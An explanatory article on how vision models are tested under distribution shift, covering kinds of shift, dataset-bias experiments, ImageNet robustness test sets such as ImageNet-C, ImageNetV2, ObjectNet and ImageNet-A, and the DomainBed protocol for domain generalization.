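# Testing vision models under distribution shift: benchmarks for object recognition, action recognition, segmentation and face recognition

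## What distribution shift is and how a benchmark reproduces it

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on. In computer vision, the difference may lie in the camera, the country, the weather, the style of a drawing or the people being filmed, and accuracy often falls as a result. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe a model that had to identify how land was used, such as for a school or a shopping mall, from satellite images. Although its training set included images from both the Americas and Africa, the model was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, a difference that a single average over all regions would have hidden.

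Researchers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they held out from training. The test images then come from the same cameras, places and years as the training images, and the score holds only for similar images, which are called in-distribution (ID). Images from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and a benchmark for distribution shift measures how much accuracy a model loses on them.

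### The kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each image X together with each label Y, and a shift has occurred when P_train(X,Y) ≠ P_test(X,Y). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call this "dataset shift" and list six other names for much the same thing. The joint distribution factors as either P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y), and most kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

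- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A classifier of cats and dogs learns from photographs and then has to label cartoons.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. The training set holds 1,000 photographs of each category, while in use some categories turn up daily and others hardly ever.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. One group of annotators writes "grass" where another writes "lawn", an example from Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*.
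- Subpopulation shift: the data are a mixture of groups, P = Σ_d q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution within group d and q_d its share. Every test group occurs in training, but the shares change. A land-use model trains mostly on one continent and then has to work on another that supplied few of its images.

The formal definitions are stricter than common usage. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the input determines the label, and label shift for problems in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Photographs fit either description, because an annotator derives the label from the picture and the animal being photographed causes the picture. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, notes that the covariate shift and label shift assumptions can both hold when the input fully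 determines the label. Real shifts also mix the two types. For example, a new hospital may have a different scanner and a different proportion of sick patients.

Handling distribution shift requires an assumption about what stays constant. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped tomorrow but the images stayed the same, a classifier with only yesterday's labels could not detect the change, let alone adapt to it. In most vision benchmarks, labels keep their meaning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares seven datasets, and only Colored MNIST is an exception. It contains tinted handwritten digits, and the relation between image and label changes from one part of the data to another.

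### What data each setting allows

A domain is a set of data collected under one condition, such as one camera, hospital, country or drawing style. Two studies may use the same domains but differ in how hard their problems are, because they allow different data in training. The settings below follow the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. There are n training domains, and if the test domain is new, it is numbered n+1.

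| Setting | Available in training | Input at test |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Labelled images from domain 1 | New images from domain 1 |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled images from domains 1 to n, and unlabelled images from domain n+1 | Images from domain n+1 |
| Domain generalization | Labelled images from domains 1 to n | Images from domain n+1 |

Of the two settings with a new test domain, domain adaptation is easier because the training method can use unlabelled images from that domain to bring the model's internal features for old and new images closer together. In domain generalization, no images from the new domain are available during training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider domain generalization the best approximation to real prediction problems, where the discrepancy between training and test data is unforeseen. That is true of a product that ships to unknown customers,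 but less so of a hospital with a year of unlabelled scans from its own machine. Before comparing two published scores, it helps to check which setting each belongs to.

The choice of score also depends on the goal. In domain generalization, the training and test domains do not overlap, and the usual measure is average accuracy on the test domains. For subpopulation shift, Koh and colleagues typically use accuracy on the worst-performing group, which is 32.8% in the satellite example.

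Recognizing shifted images is also a different task from detecting that an image is unfamiliar, although "OOD" appears in the names of both. A model can do well at one and badly at the other. A classifier of cats and dogs should label a cartoon cat "cat", but if it receives a lorry, none of its classes is right and it should flag the image or abstain. Recognition benchmarks count correct labels, while detection benchmarks count how many unfamiliar images a detector catches and how many ordinary ones it flags by mistake.

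### Telling datasets apart

Concern about distribution shift in vision predates deep learning. In 2011, Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular datasets and trained a linear support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Because the datasets had different purposes, with some showing whole scenes and others single objects, Torralba and Efros repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Side views were common in one dataset and racing cars were common in another.

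Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested every classifier on all six. Average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with a car above those without, fell from 53.4% on a classifier's own dataset to 27.5% on the others. They suspected four causes: the collectors' choice of images, photographers' habits in framing an object, labellers' choice of words, and the narrow sample of images used to represent everything other than the object.

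Not every classifier in their results scored lower on other datasets. One trained to recognize people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images, scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% on the other datasets, because two of those datasets were easy. A gap between scores on two test sets therefore combines the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the images, and we can't tell from the gap alone how much each contributes.

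Web-scale datasets also differ enough for a network to tell them apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment on YFCC (100 million images from the photo site Flickr), CC (12 million images with text from the internet) and DataComp (a billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). A modern network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. With six datasets, accuracy was 69.2%. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning, who could browse the training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4% on the three-way task. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorize these sets when they were small, but it did no better than chance on new images.

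Researchers disagree about what the network picks up. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed information from the images before classifying them. In their shorter training runs, the reference accuracy on unaltered images was 82.0%. Accuracy was 69.8% with maps that show only which kind of object occupies each pixel, 61.9% with labelled boxes around objects, and between 63.8% and 66.1% with machine-written captions. These results suggest that the collections differ in what they depict.

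Classifiers can identify which dataset an image came from, and Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute most of this ability to image size. The datasets contain images of different original resolutions, and resizing them all to a common format leaves traces. They shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Classifiers trained on these differences alone named the dataset with 88% to 89% accuracy, higher than classifiers trained on the images themselves. An extra resizing step, meant to blur the traces, cut accuracy on the real images from 84–87% to 68–72%. When they grouped the images by content, using features from the DINOv2 network and no dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 46.95% of the time.

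The resizing experiments are a convincing warning that the 84.7% overstates the difference in content. The grouping result is weaker evidence that there is hardly any such difference, because grouping finds the largest divisions among the images, and the source need not be one of them. In the same study, a simple classifier trained with dataset labels on the same DINOv2 features reached 66.91%. Captions can also hardly carry traces of resizing. Both kinds of difference seem to be present, so anyone who builds a test from two existing datasets should expect file size and compression to change along with the subject matter.

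### How the models under test learn

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). The aim is a predictor f with a low risk, meaning a low expected error E[ℓ(f(X),Y)] over the distribution P(X,Y), where the loss ℓ measures the error on one example. Nobody has the whole distribution, so training minimizes the average over the m examples at hand:

(1/m) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

With enough independent examples from P, this average is a good estimate of the risk under P, but not necessarily under any other distribution. Given several domains, ERM pools the images and ignores their domain labels. This makes it the natural baseline for methods that use those labels, as in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed, DomainBed.

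Most vision models are first pretrained on a large general collection of images, from which they learn features that are useful for many tasks. According to Liu and He, researchers found soon after 2012 that features learned from ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes, transferred well to other problems, and they went on to build far larger collections for pretraining. These collections do not need class labels, because a network can also learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Pretraining makes distribution shift harder to define, because the training data then includes the pretraining collection, and few users know in detail what it contains.

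Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on labelled examples of the target task. It may adjust all the weights, or only a final linear layer on top of fixed features (linear probing). In a domain generalization experiment, the fine-tuning examples come only from the training domains. If they include labelled images from the test domain, the problem becomes transfer learning, and a good score is no longer evidence that the model generalizes to a new domain.

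CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images and their captions instead of from a fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into a vector, and another does the same for text. For each batch of image-caption pairs, training adjusts both networks so that each image's vector is close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. Because the captions are whatever people wrote next to their pictures, they cover a much wider range of subjects than a hand-labelled dataset does.

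This allows zero-shot classification, the use of a model on a task without training on that task's labelled examples. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP computes a vector for each text and for the image, then predicts the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. The user can change the classes by editing the texts. The pretraining data may still have included images similar to those in the task, since a collection scraped from the web may well contain sketches, cartoons and satellite views.

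### Four ways to make a shifted test

A benchmark needs test images that differ from the training data and still have reliable labels. Its makers can alter existing images to create a synthetic shift, or collect unaltered images from a different source to capture a natural one.

One way to reproduce a shift is to alter existing images, as ImageNet-C does by adding noise and other corruptions. This controls the change exactly, because the same photograph exists with and without it, but the result is less realistic. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that robustness to such corruptions may not carry over to shifts between datasets. Another way is to collect new images by following an earlier dataset's procedure, as ImageNetV2 did to replicate ImageNet's validation set. This keeps the classes and procedure constant, but researchers don't know what else changed. Models were still less accurate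 on the replica, and it took further study to find out why.

A benchmark can hold out a domain, for instance by training on cartoons and other stylized pictures and testing on photographs. This controls which styles have labelled examples in training, but few deployed systems face such a task. A benchmark can also split field data by source, so that the test images come from camera traps or hospitals absent from the training set. This preserves the shift that users would meet but does not isolate its causes, since a new camera changes the background, lighting and mix of animals all at once. The categories overlap, since an unseen hospital is also a held-out domain.

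## Choosing a test set for object recognition

Six widely used test sets share some or all of their classes with ImageNet, so a classifier trained on ImageNet can label their images without further training. The ImageNet validation set, which provides the in-distribution score, has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's top prediction is correct. Each test set changes the photographs in a different way, so the choice depends on which change the tester expects when the model is in use.

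| What the tester wants to know | Test set | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do blur, noise, bad weather or compression cause errors? | ImageNet-C | 50,000 photographs, each in 75 corrupted versions | 1,000 |
| Does accuracy hold on new photographs of the same kind? | ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Does the model recognize objects from odd viewpoints and in odd places? | ObjectNet | 50,000, of which 18,574 belong to ImageNet classes | 313, of which ImageNet has 113 |
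| Does the model fail on photographs that misled an older network? | ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 |
| Does it recognize paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions? | ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 |
| Does it recognize black-and-white sketches? | ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 |

### ImageNet-C: corrupted photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by running ImageNet's validation photographs through programs that imitate 15 common kinds of damage:

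- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic distortion of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 versions of every photograph. The corruptions are not perfectly separate, because the files are lightly compressed JPEGs. An image with added noise, for example, also has slight compression damage.

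Some corruptions do more harm than others, and a plain average would mostly reflect the harshest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E_{s,c} is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error (CE) and the mean corruption error (mCE) are:

CE_c = (Σ_s E_{s,c}) / (Σ_s E_{s,c}^AlexNet), with s from 1 to 5

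mCE = (1/15) Σ_c CE_c

Suppose a model mislabels 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of foggy images at the five severity levels, which sums to 200 points. If AlexNet's errors on the same images sum to 400, the model's corruption error for fog is 200/400, or 50%. The tester repeats this calculation for the other 14 corruptions and averages all 15 results. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

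When ImageNet-C appeared, the widely used network ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, meaning that its errors were about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it mislabelled 76.7% of the images. On clean photographs its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so corruption reduced its advantage. Its corruption error varied by type of corruption and was 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass.

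A model can have a low mCE because it makes few errors on images in general. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting the clean error rate at each severity before dividing. If the model in the fog example has a clean error rate of 10% and AlexNet one of 40%, the relative corruption error is (200 − 50)/(400 − 200), or 75%. The model makes half as many errors in fog as AlexNet, but its accuracy drops three quarters as much. By this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress between AlexNet and the ResNets.

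Published ImageNet-C scores often use different conventions. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the unweighted average error and the mCE, and warns that the image-processing pipelines behind published results differ slightly. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) doesn't divide by AlexNet's errors and instead averages accuracy over 19 corruptions, the original 15 and four extras that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for further experiments. A score of 60 could therefore be good or bad, depending on the paper. Whether the model trained on the same corruptions also matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this practice and ask researchers to disclose it. For a model trained this way, a tester can use ImageNet-C̄, which adds ten corruptions that look different from the original ones.

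In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr in 100 ImageNet classes and found that results on these photographs correlated with results on synthetically blurred images. This supports using ImageNet-C to test robustness to blur, but not to natural shifts in general. In a study of 204 models by Taori and colleagues, results on synthetic tests only weakly predicted results under natural shifts.

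### ImageNetV2: new photographs of the same kind

By the late 2010s, researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same ImageNet validation images for almost a decade, so those scores might have overstated the models' accuracy on new images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test set with ImageNet's original procedure. They searched Flickr for photographs from a similar period and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out those that showed the right object. The new set has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it across a wide range of models. AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best network from 82.9% to 72.2%.

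Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old error L_S and the new error L_S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here D is the distribution behind the original test set S, and D′ is the distribution behind the new set S′. The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old images, the second is the effect of a changed distribution, and the third is chance in drawing the new images. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point at most. Each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If tuning were the main cause, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the distribution had probably changed, despite their efforts to copy it.

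Recht and colleagues suspected that the human filtering step had caused the drop in accuracy. For every image, they knew the selection frequency, the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its class. ImageNetV2 matches the selection frequencies of the original images, and accuracy on it was on average 11.8 points below the original. They also built two easier versions from the same pool. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points above it on the ten most frequently picked images per class. All three versions had correct labels, but average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest.

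Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that matching images by selection frequency had introduced a bias. About ten workers judged each image, so its measured selection frequency was a noisy estimate of the true one. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a quality filter, while the new candidates from Flickr had not. A candidate picked by seven or eight workers out of ten was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same count to have a measured frequency above its true one. As a result, the matching paired ImageNet photographs with slightly worse new ones.

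Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a simplified model. Let p_1(s) be the distribution of true selection frequencies in ImageNet and p_flickr(s) the distribution among the candidates. If these are beta distributions with parameters (α+1, β) and (α, β), and n workers judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

[n/(n+α+β)] p_1(s) + [(α+β)/(n+α+β)] p_flickr(s)

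With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so about 29% of the matched set follows the distribution of unfiltered Flickr candidates. Using more workers reduces this share, but no finite number brings it to zero.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop unexplained. The errors on ImageNetV2 are real, but about two thirds of the drop came from images that people also found less clear. A tester who attributes the full drop to the move to new photographs therefore overstates the effect of that move by a factor of about three.

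### ObjectNet: odd viewpoints and places

Photographs on the web tend to show objects the way people like to photograph them, with chairs upright and teapots from the side. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) instead had workers photograph objects in their own homes, following instructions on their phones. The instructions specified a random room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and rotation (one of 50). Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. The rejects included photographs of screens, which workers took when they didn't have the object and which models recognized very easily.

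Six networks published between 2012 and 2018 were 40 to 45 points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, measured on the 113 classes the datasets share. These classes are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. Room, viewpoint and rotation all vary together, so the overall drop doesn't isolate the effect of any one. However, ObjectNet records all three for each image, so a tester can calculate accuracy separately for each room or viewpoint. The recorded rotations are approximate because workers posed objects only to within about 20 degrees. ObjectNet also includes only objects that people have at home and can safely move.

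Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and seldom hidden. Borji (2021) objected in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that many of the photographs show several objects, whereas most ImageNet photographs show one. A model that correctly names the table beside the labelled chair gets no credit. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images from the shared classes and tested networks on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points above the published scores and 20 to 30 points above his own scores on whole images. For bananas it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

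He also had a smaller criticism of the labels, some of which name an object that doesn't stand out in the scene. Many of the images are hard for people too. Even so, he calculated that adding 25 points to the best published result would not close the gap with ImageNet. Cropping also gives the model the object's location, which it would have to find for itself in an ordinary photograph. The score on cropped images is therefore suited to a product that runs an object detector before the classifier, and the score on whole images to one that doesn't.

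ObjectNet's licence forbids updating a model's parameters on the dataset's images for any reason. Each image has a one-pixel red border that lets researchers search for copies of the images in training sets. Testers must remove the border before running the model.

### ImageNet-A: photographs that misled a ResNet-50

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted unaltered photographs that are easy for people but hard for classifiers. They used adversarial filtering, which means running a model on a large pool of images and keeping only those it gets wrong. The pool came from the nature site iNaturalist, from Flickr and from the search engine DuckDuckGo. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of every photograph and discarded the photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how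 often the same confusion could occur, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, and graduate students picked clear images by hand.

For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80 of those. The full set has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. The classes were chosen so that confusing any two would be a glaring mistake.

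A newly trained ResNet-50 classified only 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students scored about 90% on ImageNet-A. Networks that weren't used to filter the images also failed, including DenseNet-121 at around 2%, so the images expose weaknesses that many networks share. One weakness is that models rely on an object's surroundings. They labelled pictures of hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds and associated snow with shovels.

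In the dragonfly case, the filter removed the 89% of photographs in the pool that the two networks recognized or came close to recognizing. A classifier very similar to the filter must therefore score close to zero on the rest, whatever its quality, so the 2% is not an estimate of how often a ResNet-50 fails on photographs from the web.

The filter also distorts comparisons between models. AlexNet, with about 57% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 1.77% on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50, at about 76%, scored 2.17%, and the larger ResNet-152, at about 78%, scored 6.1%. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy rose by nearly 20 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by only 0.4. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, ImageNet accuracy rose by about two points and ImageNet-A accuracy by about four. Because Hendrycks and colleagues used ResNet-50 to filter the images, the steep rise just beyond it is partly a product of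 that selection and shouldn't count as a sudden gain in robustness.

### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: drawings and other renditions

ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, so drawings are a clear change of style for a model trained only on ImageNet. A model trained on web data may have seen many drawings. Both test sets in this group keep the object's shape but change or remove its usual colour and texture.

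Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch from Google Image searches for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted to black-and-white results. They collected 100 images per class, deleted the wrong ones by hand and kept 50. Where fewer than 50 were left, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach that number. AlexNet correctly classified 12.0% of the sketches, compared with 56.5% of ImageNet's photographs. It labelled one Afghan hound as a mop with 74% confidence, probably because the fur looked similar.

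ImageNet-R covers a wider range of styles, including paintings, embroidery, origami, sculptures, toys, tattoos and video-game graphics. Basart and his co-authors searched for images mainly on Flickr, had Mechanical Turk workers remove wrong results and then checked the remaining images themselves. They chose 200 classes for which renditions were common and confusing one class with another would be a serious error. ResNet-50's error rate rose by 56 percentage points, from 7.9% on ordinary photographs of these classes to 63.9% on the renditions.

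That figure depends on the baseline. ResNet-50 is about 76% accurate on all 1,000 ImageNet classes but 92% accurate on ordinary images of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, because the smaller set leaves out many near-identical classes, such as similar breeds of terrier. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R is 36%, a loss of 56 points from the 200-class score but only 40 from the 1,000-class score. A tester using either 200-class set should calculate ordinary accuracy on the same classes and limit the model's possible answers to them.

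The two sets also overlap, so good scores on both are weaker evidence than good scores on two independent sets. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from an earlier collection, almost certainly ImageNet-Sketch, since ImageNet-R's makers had to remove mirrored duplicates. They also removed completely black images and a "pirate ship" class with the wrong contents. Anyone using ImageNet-Sketch directly should check for the same faults. Because of the duplicates, ImageNet-Sketch has somewhat fewer than 50,000 distinct images.

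### Which sets still separate models

The six sets rank models differently. Hendrycks and his co-authors tested several changes to ResNet-50 on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The results below, all given as accuracy, come from their two papers.

| Model | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 36.1% |
| With training images repainted in the style of artworks | 2.3% | 41.5% |
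| With AugMix, which mixes simple alterations of each training image | 3.8% | 41.1% |
| With pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images | 11.4% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.1% | 41.3% |

Repainting the training images helped with renditions but did almost nothing for ImageNet-A, while adding more labelled photographs helped with ImageNet-A but hardly helped with renditions. A single "robustness score" averaged over the sets would hide this difference. A tester who can run only one set should choose the one that best matches the change expected in use.

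ImageNetV2 is the least useful of the six for ranking models, because it puts them in nearly the same order as ImageNet does. It is more useful for checking whether a model scores as well on a new sample of photographs. Architecture made a large difference on ImageNet-A. DeiT-base, a vision transformer (a network built without convolutions), reached 28.2%, although it too was trained only on ImageNet.

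These results are for networks from 2012 to 2021 and show how hard the test sets were at the time. They shouldn't serve as a reference level for encoders from 2025 such as DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Comparing these newer encoders with each other also takes some care, because DINOv3 learns from images without captions and usually needs linear probing, while the other two, like CLIP, can classify zero-shot. If a table mixes the two procedures, differences in score reflect the procedure as well as the encoder.

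Whether a test set can still separate two strong models depends on how many images it has and how much their scores can still rise. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p on n independent images is about 1.96 √(p(1−p)/n). At 90% accuracy, this is 0.7 percentage points for ImageNet-A's 7,500 images, 0.6 for ImageNetV2's 10,000 and 0.3 for ImageNet-R's 30,000. Two models half a point apart on ImageNet-A may well be equally good, though running both on the same images and counting those that only one gets right gives a more precise comparison. It is harder to judge how much scores can still rise, because the students' 90% on ImageNet-A is only an estimate. Above 90%, a tester should check the remaining errors by hand to see whether the model or the label is wrong.

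None of the six sets tests the effect of geography alone. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to identify types of business from Google StreetView images of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. Error rates roughly doubled on shopfronts in France, and none of the changes they made to training helped much.

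## Training on several domains and testing on an unseen one

ImageNet-C and the other object recognition sets test an already trained classifier. In domain generalization, the tester also controls the training, so the score depends on the network, the training method and how the tester picks the final model, as well as on the images. Published studies differed in all of these, so a higher score could come from a better method or from a larger network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. They published results for nine algorithms in July 2020 and for fourteen at the ICLR conference in 2021. The scores differ somewhat between the two versions.

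### One test on PACS, step by step

PACS contains 9,991 images in seven classes, such as dogs, horses and elephants, and in four domains: photos, art, cartoons and sketches. In leave-one-domain-out testing, the model trains on three domains and the tester measures its accuracy on the fourth. With sketches held out, DomainBed's procedure is:

1. Split the images of every domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
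2. Take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and replace its final layer with a new one for the seven classes.
3. Fine-tune the network on the large parts of the photos, art and cartoons, using random crops, flips and colour changes for variety.
4. Repeat the fine-tuning with 20 random choices of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the batch size.
5. Choose one of the 20 models using only the small parts.
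6. Measure the chosen model's accuracy on the large part of the sketches.

The tester then holds out the photos, the art and the cartoons in the same way and averages the four accuracies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole procedure three times, with new splits, hyperparameters and starting weights each time, because a lucky draw of hyperparameters can make a method score highest.

In the July 2020 version, ERM scored 97.8% on photos, 88.1% on art, 79.1% on sketches and 77.9% on cartoons, an average of 85.7%. The photo score is the least informative because the network was pretrained on ImageNet's photographs. Two later groupings of the test images, DomainBed-IP and DomainBed-OOP, address this overlap with the pretraining data.

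Measuring how much accuracy drops on a new domain also requires the score on held-out images from the training domains. Frikha, Krompaß and Tresp (2021), in *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption*, calculated this score from DomainBed's published logs. On PACS, ERM reached 97.0% on the training domains and 85.5% on unseen ones (in the ICLR version). Both averages cover the same four domains, because each is left out of training in turn, so the 11.5-point drop isn't due to one average covering easier domains. On Office-Home, a dataset of household and office objects, the drop was 15.6 points.

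### The seven datasets

The accuracies in the last column are ERM's averages over the held-out domains in the July 2020 version, with training-domain validation.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | What changes | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of the link between colour and label | 2 | 70,000 | Meaning of the colour | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles from 0° to 75° | 10 | 70,000 | Rotation of the digit | 98.0% |
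| VLCS | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 5 | 10,729 | Source of the photographs | 77.4% |
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | Style | 85.7% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs | 65 | 15,588 | Style and setting | 67.5% |
| Terra Incognita | 4 camera locations | 10 | 24,788 | Place and background | 47.2% |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 345 | 586,575 | Style | 41.2% |

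Colored MNIST tests whether a model relies on an easy clue, colour, that changes between domains. Each digit is red or blue, and its shape and colour are both imperfect clues to the label. The shape clue has a strength of 0.75 in every domain, while the colour clue has a strength of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9, depending on the domain. If these numbers are the shares of images in which the clue matches the label, and the test domain is the one with 0.9, a model can do well in training by predicting the opposite of what the colour indicates. It would be right 90% and 70% of the time in the two training domains, an average of 80%, compared with 75% for a model that used only shape. On the test domain, its accuracy would fall to 10%, while the shape model would still get 75%.

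Rotated MNIST no longer separates methods, because all nine algorithms scored between 97.9% and 98.1% with training-domain validation. Both MNIST variants also need a restriction on training, because the tester knows in advance what will change. Adding rotated digits to the training images, for example, would show the model the shift it is supposed to be tested on. Earlier studies made every Rotated MNIST domain from the same 1,000 digits, which put the test digits into the training set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz corrected this in DomainBed by giving each domain different digits.

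The domains of VLCS are four older photograph collections, so they differ in the way Torralba and Efros found when they trained a classifier to tell datasets apart. Terra Incognita contains images from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, and the held-out domain is a camera in a new place. Of the seven datasets, it is the closest to a problem that users have, and iWildCam, part of WILDS, applies the same idea to many more cameras. ERM's accuracy on Terra Incognita ranged from 37.6% at one location to 57.9% at another. The range on DomainNet was even wider, from 12.8% on quick drawings to 60.6% on photographs. Testers should report accuracy on each domain separately for both datasets.

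### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

A tester usually chooses among models with validation images from the same distribution as the test images, which domain generalization rules out. DomainBed offers three ways to choose, here with sketches as the test domain:

- Training-domain validation: pool the small parts of the photos, art and cartoons, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
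- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation: for each choice of hyperparameters, train three extra models, one without photos, one without art and one without cartoons. Test each on the domain it missed, choose the hyperparameters with the best average, and retrain on all three domains. This assumes that all the domains, including the test domain, are draws from one larger population, so that success on unseen cartoons is a guide to success on unseen sketches.
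- Oracle selection: choose the model with the highest accuracy on the small part of the sketches. This assumes that the user has labelled images from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark, but it is useful for research on methods that have no selection rule yet. They allow each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the test domain, one for each choice of hyperparameters, each at the end of training. Without a limit, a researcher could train on the test domain. Oracle scores can be too high, but the limit can also make them too low because it reduces the number of hyperparameter choices tested. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the number of oracle images instead, but the scores then varied too much.

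Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), for example, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss, and DomainBed tries weights for this penalty from 0.1 to 100,000. Each weight produces a different model, and picking one requires an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. Making such an assumption is the central problem of domain generalization, so the selection rule is part of the solution. Researchers who don't report how they chose a model may also have used the test images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to specify a rule with every method and to label any oracle results clearly.

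The July 2020 results show how much the choice of rule can matter:

| Selection rule | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST | ERM, average of seven datasets | IRM, average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

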